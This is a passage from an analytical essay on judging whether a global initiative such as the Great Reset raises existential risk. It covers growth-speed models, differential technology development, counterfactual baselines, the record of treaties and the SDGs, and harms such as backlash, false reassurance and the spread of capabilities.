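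All this helps only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect a fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate can then rise before it falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve in the economics of pollution. In their model, long-term survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

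In an illustrative simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today, keeps rising for about 25 years and then falls. The probability of surviving from now on is about 65%. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that probability by about 0.7 percentage points (70 basis points). On the same figures, a programme that permanently brought all technology forward by one month would raise it by roughly half a basis point.

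The result also depends on the end date. The ten-year jump skips a decade of danger but brings the most dangerous years closer. By the simulation's figures, it would lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens but raise the chance of one in the next 15 years from about 1.7% to about 2.1%. An assessment of a programme that changes the speed of growth should give both short-period and long-period results, because they can have opposite signs.

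### When the danger comes from inventing things

The result assumes that the danger comes from living with a technology. Sometimes it comes from inventing the technology, as when a laboratory makes a new virus without knowing what it will do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. Speeding up increases the total if doing several experiments at once makes each one more dangerous.

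They express this by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power. Doubling the speed halves the time spent, but it also multiplies the hazard rate by 2 to that power. Starting from a cumulative hazard of 0.2 and an 82% chance of survival, the results are:

| Power | Yearly hazard when speed doubles | Cumulative hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (speed itself adds no danger) | Unchanged | 0.1 | 90% |
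| 1 (each invention has a fixed risk) | Doubles | 0.2 | 82% |
| 2 (hurrying makes each invention riskier) | Quadruples | 0.4 | 67% |

A power above 1 is plausible when people need time to learn from one invention before making the next. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a case in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, leaving people far less time to deal with a similar range of challenges. But some safety measures cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which costs about the same however many laboratories are at work. Other measures, such as safety equipment, have to be bought separately for each laboratory.

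The real world probably has both kinds of danger, in which case some speed minimises the total risk. Suppose that at today's speed existing technologies contribute a cumulative hazard of 0.2 and new inventions contribute 0.05, with a power of 2, for a total of 0.25. At twice the speed, each contributes 0.1, for a total of 0.2. At four times the speed, the total is back to 0.25. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. A passage that the business newsletter 2PM quotes in *Strategy* (2026) adds that transition risk can limit that rate, but that the rate stays positive as long as existing technology poses any risk.

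The result can also fail if safety policy doesn't speed up when technology does. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, technology keeps making the world more dangerous, while laws and protective tools reduce the danger on a fixed timetable. Civilisation may survive forever if technology grows slowly enough for protection to outpace the danger, but the chance of long-term survival falls to zero if technology grows faster. A fixed timetable seems a real possibility, since treaties often take many years to negotiate regardless of what laboratories are doing.

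Whether growth lowers existential risk therefore depends partly on how quickly governments respond to danger, an empirical question that cannot be resolved with the model. Goff, in a summary of the work, notes that the models are theoretical and assume that all technology advances together. That assumption matters a great deal for judging an initiative, because real programmes nearly always favour some technologies over others.

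### Changing the order of inventions

An initiative could also change which inventions come first instead of changing the overall speed. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, recommend delaying technologies that increase risk and bringing forward those that reduce it. Technologies that reduce risk include defences against a dangerous technology, ways of making it safer, and less risky substitutes for it. Governments already bring forward low-emission energy in this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed the general idea in *Superintelligence*, and Sandberg, in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*, finds a possible forerunner in ancient China. During the Warring States era, the followers of Mo Zi developed defensive warfare and taught it to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

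The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the speed of research. Suppose that a tool for designing deadly viruses arrives ten years before a vaccine that works against them, and that the risk in between is 0.5% a year. The total risk during the gap is about 5%. Doubling the speed of all research cuts the gap to five years and the risk to about 2.5%. Bringing only the vaccine forward by eight years cuts the gap to two years and the risk to about 1%, and getting the vaccine first removes this risk entirely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly concede that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more about pandemics than speeding up or slowing down research in general.

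This strategy requires someone who can predict which technologies will be dangerous and can change when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both conditions sometimes hold, and that the approach can still be useful after a harmful technology has begun to spread. It is harder to apply to technologies that serve both attack and defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of tools that find software flaws, which defenders can fix and attackers can exploit. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests asking whether defenders can put such a tool to use before harmful uses spread. A programme might do more good by giving hospitals and power companies early access than by funding the tool itself.

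The third component of the Great Reset does not favour protective technologies over dangerous ones, so a government could satisfy it by funding biology in general. A version that paid for vaccine factories and early detection of outbreaks would have a much clearer case for reducing existential risk. Ending a fossil-fuel subsidy also looks slightly better than the original five-link chain implied, because raising the price of fossil fuels gives companies a reason to develop substitutes sooner, which other countries can then adopt.

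## Estimating what would happen without the initiative

Suppose a G20 government takes part in the Great Reset and ends a fossil-fuel subsidy a year later. Even if ending the subsidy lowers the risk of extreme warming, the Great Reset may have made no difference, because the government might have ended the subsidy anyway. An assessor therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of what would happen without the initiative. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with the initiative and the baseline.

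### Building a baseline

The world just before the launch is the easiest baseline to use, but usually a bad one. World carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 5% in 2020, mainly because lockdowns kept people at home, and most of the fall reversed in 2021. An assessor who compared each year with the one before would credit the Great Reset with the fall and blame it for the rebound.

A better baseline takes three steps:

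1. Project the trends that already existed, using several years of data from before the launch, and give a range instead of a single line.
2. List the policies already under way, such as laws that parliaments had passed, budgets they had approved and negotiations that had begun. Each entry needs a date.
3. Go through the results that people expect from the initiative and ask whether it adds each one to the list, brings it forward, relabels it or displaces something else.

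The answer to the last question can matter more than how good the policy is. Suppose that a network for detecting new diseases would lower existential risk by 0.2 basis points for every year it operates, and that the assessment covers 30 years. (All the figures are invented.)

| What the initiative does | What would have happened otherwise | Counterfactual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the network | Nobody would have built it | −6 basis points |
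| Brings it forward | The same network would have opened three years later | −0.6 basis points |
| Relabels it | The same network would have opened on the same day under another name | 0 |
| Displaces something better | The money would have paid for a network that lowered risk by 0.3 basis points a year | +3 basis points |

The network would look the same at its opening in all four cases. Displacement is the easiest to miss, because a project that loses its funding usually gets little publicity. It can also happen without any funding being moved. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, points out that negotiating a treaty may draw attention away from more important work.

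Usually an assessor can't be sure what a government would have done, so the baseline has to be a probability:

counterfactual effect = effect of the policy × [P(policy with the initiative) − P(policy without it)]

If the network would lower risk by 6 basis points and the initiative raises the chance that governments build it from 50% to 60%, the initiative's expected counterfactual effect is −0.6 basis points. Supporters often argue as though governments would never build the network without the initiative, which in this example would make the initiative look six times as effective as it is.

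Naomi Klein's charge that the Great Reset mostly repackaged what Davos already did implies that the two probabilities were nearly equal. The dates give the charge a good deal of support. On 27 May 2020, a week before the launch, the European Commission proposed the recovery fund that Schwab cited. In January 2020, the World Economic Forum had published draft common environmental and social measures for companies. A company that adopted those measures in 2021 may have done so because of the Great Reset, but it could have been planning to before the programme had a name.

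Relabelling an existing policy can still have effects. A well-known name can make the policy harder for the next government to cancel, or it can give opponents a target, as it did in Alberta. The best evidence that the programme did more than repackage existing policies would be a decision that it changed, such as a cabinet's decision to end a subsidy it had planned to keep.

### How often broad commitments change behaviour

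If nobody can find out what an initiative changed, the record of similar initiatives can provide a starting estimate. The UN's Sustainable Development Goals are probably the closest match for the Great Reset. In 2015 the General Assembly adopted 17 goals, with 169 targets, covering poverty, inequality, growth, health and the environment. Governments were to meet most of the targets by 2030, but the goals have no legal force, and each government can interpret them as it likes.

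In 2022 a team of 61 researchers published an assessment of more than 3,000 studies of the political impact of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They looked for changes in how people talk, in laws and policies, and in institutions, such as a new government office or committee. Most of the changes they found were in how people talk. Governments and companies often used the language of the goals, and by then 176 countries had presented voluntary reviews of their progress at the UN. Some governments had set up coordinating bodies, but there was little sign that governments had moved substantial amounts of money or passed stricter laws because of the goals.

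Much of the apparent progress was also relabelling. Governments tended to pick the goals that matched what they already wanted to do. Paraguay's national development plan for 2030 dates from 2014, a year before the UN adopted the goals, and the government never merged the two. Four years after the UN adopted the goals, South Africa adopted an energy plan under which coal would still supply 59% of its electricity in 2030.

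The true effect could be even smaller, since many of the studies assumed that the goals had caused any change after 2015 that was in line with them. On the other hand, the studies appeared between 2016 and April 2021, so the assessment could have missed slower reforms. It also relied mainly on work in English and had little data on the poorest countries. Because of these gaps, it could have missed some important local successes, but thousands of studies probably would not have overlooked a worldwide shift in spending.

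A narrower commitment, the World Health Organization's voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad, did no better. Researchers interviewed informants in four high-income countries about what the code had changed, and most said it had not directly led to any significant change in policy or regulation. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that the answers were strikingly similar eleven months and four years after the code's adoption. Informants can misremember or not know why a minister acted, but their answers are at least evidence about what would have happened without the code, which a count of speeches mentioning it would not be.

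An evaluator should initially expect less of the Great Reset than of the goals. Unlike the goals, it had no formal agreement from the UN's members, no numerical targets and no regular forum for reviewing progress.

### Whether treaties do better

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combines studies of treaties using the methods that medical researchers use to combine drug trials. The results are relevant to voluntary goals because one might expect a binding treaty to change more. A search of 11 databases returned 24,096 records, which included 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to combine in a meta-analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

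Trade and finance treaties consistently moved outcomes in the intended direction. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Individual treaties in those fields may still have worked, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some had not received enough rigorous study.

The meta-analysis also provides more information about the direction of effects than about their size. The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A fall of 10 percentage points with a standard error of 5 gets the same score as a fall of 1 point with a standard error of 0.5. An assessor cannot convert this score back into lives saved or emissions avoided. Reviews of a single kind of policy can provide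 more information about size. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, on carbon pricing, expresses every result as the percentage difference between observed emissions and estimated emissions without the policy.

Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that might make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Rules on transparency, oversight and complaints seemed to make no difference. This matters for vague initiatives because drafters usually offer reporting and review in place of penalties. But according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, only nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, along with two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. The case for enforcement outside trade and finance therefore rests on two treaties. Hoffman's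 team had planned the comparison in its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which makes a chance pattern somewhat less likely but doesn't make up for the small sample.

Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement, according to Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Perhaps governments keep trade agreements mostly because they gain from them. If so, attaching other goals to a trade agreement might not help those goals much. *Pursuing Environmental and Social Objectives Through Trade Agreements*, by Francois, Hoekman and colleagues, found roughly that. It covered more than 180 countries over several decades and separated binding provisions on labour, the environment and civil rights from non-binding ones. Overall, adding such provisions brought no consistent improvement.

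Even estimates of a trade treaty's success depend on the baseline. Economists still disagree about how much the World Trade Organization has increased trade. Their estimates depend partly on whether they separate its effect from that of its members' other trade agreements.

Hoffman and colleagues also reported that some treaties may have done harm, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the treaties did little good. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them. That could explain a lack of improvement, but it also makes it harder to blame the treaty for any decline, since governments planning more repression may have been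 keener to sign. Nearly every country has ratified the convention, so there are few other countries to compare. Human rights raters have also changed their standards over time, so a worse score can reflect stricter rating.

Smaller negotiations seemed to produce more effective treaties. Poirier contrasts agreements between fewer than five or so countries with those that hundreds sign. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that negotiators gradually weaken the text when they need everyone's consent. This makes Schwab's call for every country to take part look unpromising.

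The effects of treaties were also largest around the signing. Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman's own account of the research, reports much smaller effects at ratification and none when treaties came into force. Hoffman thinks this shows that treaties work through the social pressure of negotiating them. That would be encouraging for programmes like the Great Reset, which consist largely of meetings. However, governments may also sign treaties when they are already about to change course, which would produce the same pattern even if the treaties had no effect.

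Neither the assessment of the development goals nor the treaty meta-analysis gives a success rate that an assessor could apply directly. For a broad programme with no enforcement, a starting estimate of perhaps a 5% or 10% chance of a substantial change in laws or spending seems reasonable. A specific promise by someone able to keep it would justify a higher estimate.

### The Montreal Protocol and the world avoided

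The most important exception is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Countries have since phased out about 98% of these chemicals. For this treaty, scientists can estimate part of the baseline from physics and chemistry by simulating a "world avoided" in which people kept making them.

A team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman ran such a simulation in 2009, assuming that production would have kept growing by 3% a year. In their model, the world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980, and the radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled in summer across the northern mid-latitudes. In 2021, a team led by Paul Young of Lancaster University added the effects on climate. They estimated that the world would have been about 2.5°C warmer by the end of this century, 1.7°C from the chemicals' own greenhouse effect and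 0.8°C from damaged plants taking up less carbon.

These figures are probably the upper end of the treaty's effect. They assume that governments would have done nothing for 80 years while the ozone disappeared, and a simulation of the atmosphere can't test that assumption. The United States had already banned the chemicals in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the treaty's early cuts were largely ones that countries were willing to make on their own. A fairer baseline might have most rich countries acting ten or fifteen years later and poorer countries later still. The effect would then be smaller but still large, because the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades and every year of delay adds to the damage.

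Several things made the treaty unusually likely to work. It named the chemicals and set dates for cutting them. Relatively few companies made them, and substitutes were being developed. Richer countries paid poorer ones to switch. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* suggests why the last of these matters. Some treaties let members punish a cheat by withholding a benefit from that country alone, such as access to a market. The paper calls this club reciprocity. Under a climate treaty, the other members' main threat is to stop cutting their own emissions, which hurts everyone, including themselves. This threat becomes less believable as the group grows. Enforcement rules alone do not solve the problem. The Kyoto Protocol had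 such rules, but the benefits it offered members, such as tradable emissions credits, were too poorly designed for anyone to withhold them as a penalty.

The paper tests the idea by comparing countries that took on commitments with a weighted average of countries that did not. It finds no distinguishable effect of Kyoto or the 2015 Paris Agreement on emissions. The same method shows a sharp fall in hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, among countries that joined the 2016 Kigali Amendment extending the Montreal Protocol to cover them. Since Kigali attracted a similar set of countries in the same period, the result suggests that the method can detect an effect when there is one. It is weaker evidence that the treaty's design made the difference, because replacing a group of industrial gases is far easier than replacing fossil fuels throughout an economy.

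No version of the Great Reset resembled this. One that did might have ten governments refusing to sell laboratory equipment to countries that barred safety inspectors from their laboratories.

### Tracing influence without a control group

Evaluators cannot calculate a baseline from physics for most initiatives, and they rarely have a good comparison group. They have developed several methods for such cases.

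Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed around 2000, starts from a written chain of causes like the one for the fossil-fuel subsidy. The evaluator collects evidence for each link, lists rival explanations, writes an account of what the programme probably contributed, and then looks for more evidence where that account is weakest. If a government ended a subsidy in 2021, rival explanations might include a low oil price that made the change painless, a budget deficit, or a condition attached to a loan. The method can show that a programme plausibly helped and that the obvious alternatives do not explain everything, but it cannot show how much of the change the programme caused.

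The estimate also depends heavily on who makes it. *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement* (Selin and Selin, 2026) examines how the members of seven treaties on ozone, climate, mercury and long-lasting pollutants evaluate those treaties. The members choose the indicators, decide how to address causation, and may then revise the treaty. Selin and Selin conclude that such evaluations are political processes that members use to learn and to hold one another to account. An official finding of success is therefore useful evidence, but an assessor should check which rival explanations the members considered.

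Process tracing means examining a single decision more closely, using documents, dates and interviews. If ministers decided to end the subsidy in May 2020, the Great Reset cannot have been the reason, because Schwab launched it in June. Evaluators call this a hoop test because a true explanation must pass it, though passing proves little. Finding a "smoking gun" strongly supports an explanation, but failing to find one proves little.

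How strong a piece of evidence is depends on how much likelier it would be if the explanation were true:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the programme was the cause) ÷ P(evidence if it was not)

Suppose an assessor gives a 10% chance that the Great Reset caused the decision, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then finds a cabinet paper naming it as a reason. If such a paper would exist 30% of the time when the programme was the cause and 2% of the time otherwise, finding it multiplies the odds by 15 and raises the probability to about 63%. If the paper does not exist, the probability falls only to about 7%. But officials tend to cite fashionable programmes even when these did not affect their decisions, as the history of the Sustainable Development Goals shows. If they would mention the Great Reset 20% of the time when it had made no difference, finding the paper raises the probability to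 only 14%.

Process tracing can support a fairly confident conclusion about one decision, but it provides little evidence about whether the same thing happened in other countries or how the decision affected existential risk.

For amounts, the best option is often a synthetic comparison, the method used in the study of Kyoto, Paris and Kigali. In its basic form, the researcher builds an artificial twin for a participating country by averaging several non-participants, with weights that make the average follow the country's history closely before the initiative began:

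estimated effect = the country's actual outcome − weighted average of the non-participants' outcomes

If a country's emissions fall from 100 to 90 after it joins an initiative, and those of a similar country that didn't join fall from 100 to 92, the estimated effect of joining is −2. Comparing only the first country's emissions before and after it joined would give −10.

A twin built from non-participating countries is only useful if the initiative doesn't affect those countries. If subsidies in participating countries make solar panels cheaper everywhere, emissions fall in the other countries too, and the comparison will understate the benefit. It will overstate the benefit if factories move abroad to avoid the new rules and raise emissions there. If every country joins, there are no countries left to build a twin from. And since no country has a history of existential catastrophes to match,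 the method can measure only the earlier steps leading up to one.

### Why a low success rate does not settle the sign

A poor record shrinks the expected effect of an initiative. Let p be the probability that it changes behaviour:

expected effect = p × (effect if it changes behaviour) + (1 − p) × (effect if it does not)

If an initiative would lower existential risk by 50 basis points if it succeeded and change nothing if it failed, a 10% chance of success lowers expected risk by 5 basis points and a 1% chance lowers it by 0.5. If an initiative would instead raise risk when governments carried it out, a low chance of that happening makes the expected harm smaller but doesn't turn it into a benefit. The finding that most global commitments change little is therefore a reason to expect a small effect, and whether that effect is good or bad depends on the initiative's mechanisms.

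The exception is when failure has effects of its own. Suppose a failed programme takes up the time of diplomats who would otherwise have finished a pandemic agreement, and that this raises risk by 1 basis point. With a 10% chance of success, the expected change in risk is −4.1 basis points. With a 1% chance, it is about +0.5. The break-even chance of success is just under 2%.

The evidence on treaties and goals also mostly concerns intended effects. A programme can fail at all its aims and still provoke a backlash or give a government an excuse for something it already wanted to do. A record of broken promises is no reason to think such side effects are rare.

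## Searching for ways the initiative could raise risk

The people behind a programme usually explain at length how it could help. They rarely list the ways it could do harm, so an assessor has to search for them. The versions are a good place to start because they already name actors and instruments. For each actor and each instrument in each version, ask:

1. Who would respond, and how? This includes rival governments, companies that stand to lose money, and people who know only the programme's name.
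2. What would people neglect because of it?
3. What would become harder to undo?
4. What capability would spread, and to whom?

In the partial version of the Great Reset, for example, one actor is a finance ministry that ends a fuel subsidy. Drivers might protest, and voters might replace the government with one that opposes climate policy. Officials would have less time for other work. But a later government could easily restore the subsidy, and no dangerous capability would spread. The answers differ for other actors. If a health ministry used Schwab's agenda to justify paying for new biology laboratories, the main worry would be that more people learned to engineer pathogens. If a government made its pandemic surveillance permanent, the main worry would be that nobody could later end it.

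Each harm on the list needs a mechanism, just as each benefit does. Without this rule the search would never end, because almost anything can lead to something bad. A fuel protest that brings down a government matters a great deal to that country but probably barely changes existential risk.

The founders of a programme should not do this search alone. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* describes what Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. If ten people each estimate the value of a risky initiative that would do harm, some will be too optimistic even if their average estimate is correct. If everyone acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic person will go ahead. Whoever launched a programme is therefore likely to be among the people who most overrate it. People who considered launching something similar and decided not to are worth consulting.

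Most of the harms that matter for existential risk are of six kinds:

| Harm | How it could raise existential risk | When it can begin |
|---|---|---|
| Backlash | Opponents organise against the programme and against other policies that would have lowered risk | When people hear about it |
| False reassurance | People think somebody has dealt with a danger and stop preparing for it | When leaders announce or sign it |
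| Diverted attention and money | Staff and funds leave more useful work | When leaders announce it |
| Spread of dangerous capabilities | More people can make something that could cause a catastrophe | When training, equipment or funding arrives |
| Concentrated power | A few people gain control that nobody else can check | When they receive new powers |
| Lock-in | A bad choice becomes too costly or dangerous to reverse | Usually years later |

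An initiative can cause backlash, false reassurance and diverted attention without being implemented, but most of its benefits depend on implementation. A promise to end a subsidy does not cut emissions until a government ends the subsidy. A speech may persuade a minister, but the minister must act before the risk falls. If the Great Reset is only talk, which is probably the most likely version, it would therefore bring almost none of the benefits and may still bring some of the harms.

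### Backlash against the Great Reset

The backlash began before anyone had carried out any part of the programme. *The 'Great Reset'* (Gallagher and O'Connor, 2024), an explainer for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, reports that the first video calling it a "New World Order power grab" appeared four days after the launch. By November 2020, prominent American and Canadian commentators were describing it as a plot by liberal elites. That month, a clip went viral of the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, telling a UN meeting that the pandemic was an opportunity for a "reset". According to the BBC's *What is the Great Reset*, it is unclear whether he meant the World Economic Forum's programme.

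In one popular version of the theory, a global elite had planned the pandemic and was using lockdowns to destroy the economy and bring in a socialist world government, which would nonetheless serve powerful capitalists. The BBC counted more than eight million interactions with the term "Great Reset" on Facebook and almost two million shares on Twitter. People can share a term for many reasons, so these figures are better evidence of attention than of belief in the theory.

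Vision of Humanity's *The Great Reset Conspiracy* includes an ISD analysis of how the theory spread on Dutch-language Facebook. Posts mentioning the Great Reset rose from an average of 1.5 a day in June 2020 to 13.6 in December and 28 in January 2021. On 26 January, the day the WEF opened an online meeting on the theme, the populist party leader Thierry Baudet asked on Facebook whether the virus was a "crowbar" for a new world order. His two posts that day each drew about 10,000 interactions, when only five earlier Dutch posts on the subject had drawn more than 1,000.

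Some of the consequences were violent. Gallagher and O'Connor report that the neo-fascist group Forza Nuova joined violent protests in Rome in October 2021 and targeted a hospital emergency room, as part of a campaign against the Great Reset and Italy's vaccination certificates.

The BBC and ISD both partly blame the programme's vagueness for the conspiracy theories. The BBC thought that the lack of clarity, together with the WEF's influence, gave the theories room to grow, and Gallagher and O'Connor argue that it let anyone interpret the programme as they liked. This is plausible, since the WEF had no clear plan it could cite to refute a claim about forced vaccination. But neither account compares the Great Reset with a similar programme that was clear. Conspiracy theorists have told much the same story about the UN's development goals, which are much more specific, and about "15-minute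 cities", a fairly concrete idea in town planning. A more precise Great Reset might have attracted a smaller backlash, but it probably would still have attracted some.

The backlash matters most for existential risk if it weakens the response to a later disaster. People who believe that governments used the last pandemic to enslave them may refuse to isolate or take a vaccine in the next one, which would make a global outbreak more likely. The backlash could also weaken climate policy. Melanie Smith, an analyst, told the BBC that climate-change deniers were using the theory to dismiss renewable energy as part of an elite plan for control.

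An assessor should compare harms, like benefits, with what would have happened without the initiative. Stories about a totalitarian world government had circulated since the 1960s, and a pandemic with lockdowns would have revived them anyway. The slogan most often held against the WEF, about owning nothing and being happy, came from a video it released in 2016, before the Great Reset. The Great Reset may therefore have given existing suspicions a new label more often than it created new ones. It also drew ordinary political criticism, for example of the influence of unelected people like Schwab. An assessor should not count all criticism as harm, because criticism that stopped a bad policy would be a benefit.

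### Neglect and false reassurance

A programme can also do harm by making others think that someone is already doing the work. 80,000 Hours reports that when it announced it would research how people could do the most good with their careers, others in the effective altruism movement put off starting similar projects. The worst case is a project that someone announces but never really begins, because it keeps others away without doing the work. An assessor of the Great Reset could look for foundations or governments that dropped their own plans because the WEF had planned a summit. The WEF later cancelled the summit, so nothing would have replaced those plans.

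False reassurance is more dangerous when the threat is hidden. The usual cautionary example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed in 1972. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls it the first disarmament treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile microbes or toxins for hostile purposes, but the treaty did not provide for inspections. Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) explains that members with suspicions could only consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

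The Soviet Union built by far the largest biological weapons programme in history, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) puts the number of research, development and production facilities at 40 to 50. At least seven or eight reserve plants could together have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to.

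According to Leitenberg, the Soviet leadership approved the expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty was signed. The signing therefore cannot have caused the decision, and the dates do not support the conclusion that the treaty backfired. The leaders did know the treaty was coming, though, as they had dropped their opposition to a separate ban on biological weapons earlier that year.

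In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) attributes the decision to six factors, of which only the last clearly involves the treaty. The Soviet Union already had a programme dating from 1928, and a civilian biotechnology industry that could serve as cover for a larger programme. Leading biologists wanted money for genetic engineering and knew that a military argument was the best way to get it. The armed forces tended to copy any new Western technology, and their planners thought that biological weapons might be decisive in a war with the United States or China. Finally, there was a good chance of keeping the programme secret, which let Moscow appear to be complying with the treaty.

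American actions may have contributed as well. President Richard Nixon ended the US offensive programme in November 1969, but for over a year afterwards American agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that it was secretly continuing. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought this deception might have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee documents he had seen never mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about what happened in 1971.

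The treaty could still have done harm by making other countries less watchful. Zilinskas writes that its weaknesses became widely understood only between 1989, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected, and 1992. Zanders, in *Challenges to Disarmament Regimes*, adds that a violation puts the countries that kept their word at a disadvantage, because they can't respond in kind. But the United States had given up its biological weapons more than two years before the signing, so the treaty did not create this disadvantage for the Soviet Union's main rival. Complacency also cannot have been the only obstacle to inspections, because governments failed to agree on them even after the deception was public. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a decade-long effort to add verification, which collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

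A fair assessment would also compare the treaty with the realistic alternative in 1972. Britain's original draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but Leitenberg notes that American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The Soviet Union would not consider on-site inspections until the second half of the 1980s, so the alternative was probably no treaty, and the Soviet programme would probably have grown without one. The treaty also made the programme illegal, which helped once it came to light. As many as fifteen times in 1990 and 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government to close the programme. They failed, but in 1992 the United States forced President Boris Yeltsin to admit publicly that it had existed.

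On this evidence, the treaty probably did not enlarge the Soviet programme, and it may have lowered the risk slightly by discouraging other countries and giving them grounds to object. It did serious harm only if governments would have spied harder or prepared better defences without it. The same test applies to a new initiative. If nobody would otherwise have worked on the danger, false reassurance can do little harm.

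### Atoms for Peace and the spread of capabilities

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower gave a speech at the UN called "Atoms for Peace". The United States then began a programme of the same name, which supplied nuclear equipment and information to schools, hospitals and research institutions at home and abroad. Other countries also exported civilian nuclear technology. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues that suppliers unintentionally helped to spread nuclear weapons while trying to strengthen alliances, limit their adversaries' influence and secure oil.

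Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to begin a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that looked innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Civilian work trains people and builds facilities that a weapons programme can use, so a government that later feels threatened can build a bomb more cheaply and quickly.

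Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, examined whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek weapons, and reached a more reassuring conclusion. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction began weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51% a year, compared with 0.20% for other countries. But the higher rate comes from only four weapons programmes, and one of these is doubtful because Iran had suspended work on its reactor when it began seeking a bomb.

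Wealthier and more industrial countries are better able to build both reactors and bombs, so Miller ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for industrial capacity, income or political conditions. None showed a statistically significant link between nuclear power and seeking weapons at the usual 95% level, and in seven of them countries with more nuclear power were slightly less likely to seek weapons. In one adjusted model, having an energy programme raised the odds by 40%, while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven. Miller concedes that weapons programmes are so rare that the tests could miss a modest effect.

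The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, including those for training and research, while Miller counted power stations. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement related to nuclear power but never started building a reactor. Sharing knowledge may make weapons more likely, while a large power programme may also bring restraints. Causation may also run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help. Fuhrmann's finding is therefore good evidence that such help can be dangerous, but weaker evidence of how much of the danger it caused.

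Miller identifies two restraints on building weapons. Power stations are large and depend on foreign suppliers, so intelligence agencies and inspectors can monitor them. Suppliers can also withhold the fuel and parts the stations need if a country starts building weapons. Governments that feared the spread of weapons deliberately strengthened both restraints, and Miller suggests their fear may have been a self-defeating prophecy. If so, the weak link between power stations and bombs does not show that the worry was unnecessary.

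Someone judging a programme that spreads a technology should therefore ask which restraints would spread with it. A version of the Great Reset that paid for biology laboratories in many countries would probably have weaker restraints than one that paid for nuclear reactors, because a small laboratory is much harder to spot and does not depend on a fuel supply that foreign governments can cut off. The programme might still be worthwhile if it led to better vaccines, but the assessor would have to count the newly trained people and new equipment as both a benefit and a risk.

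### Would stronger global government help?

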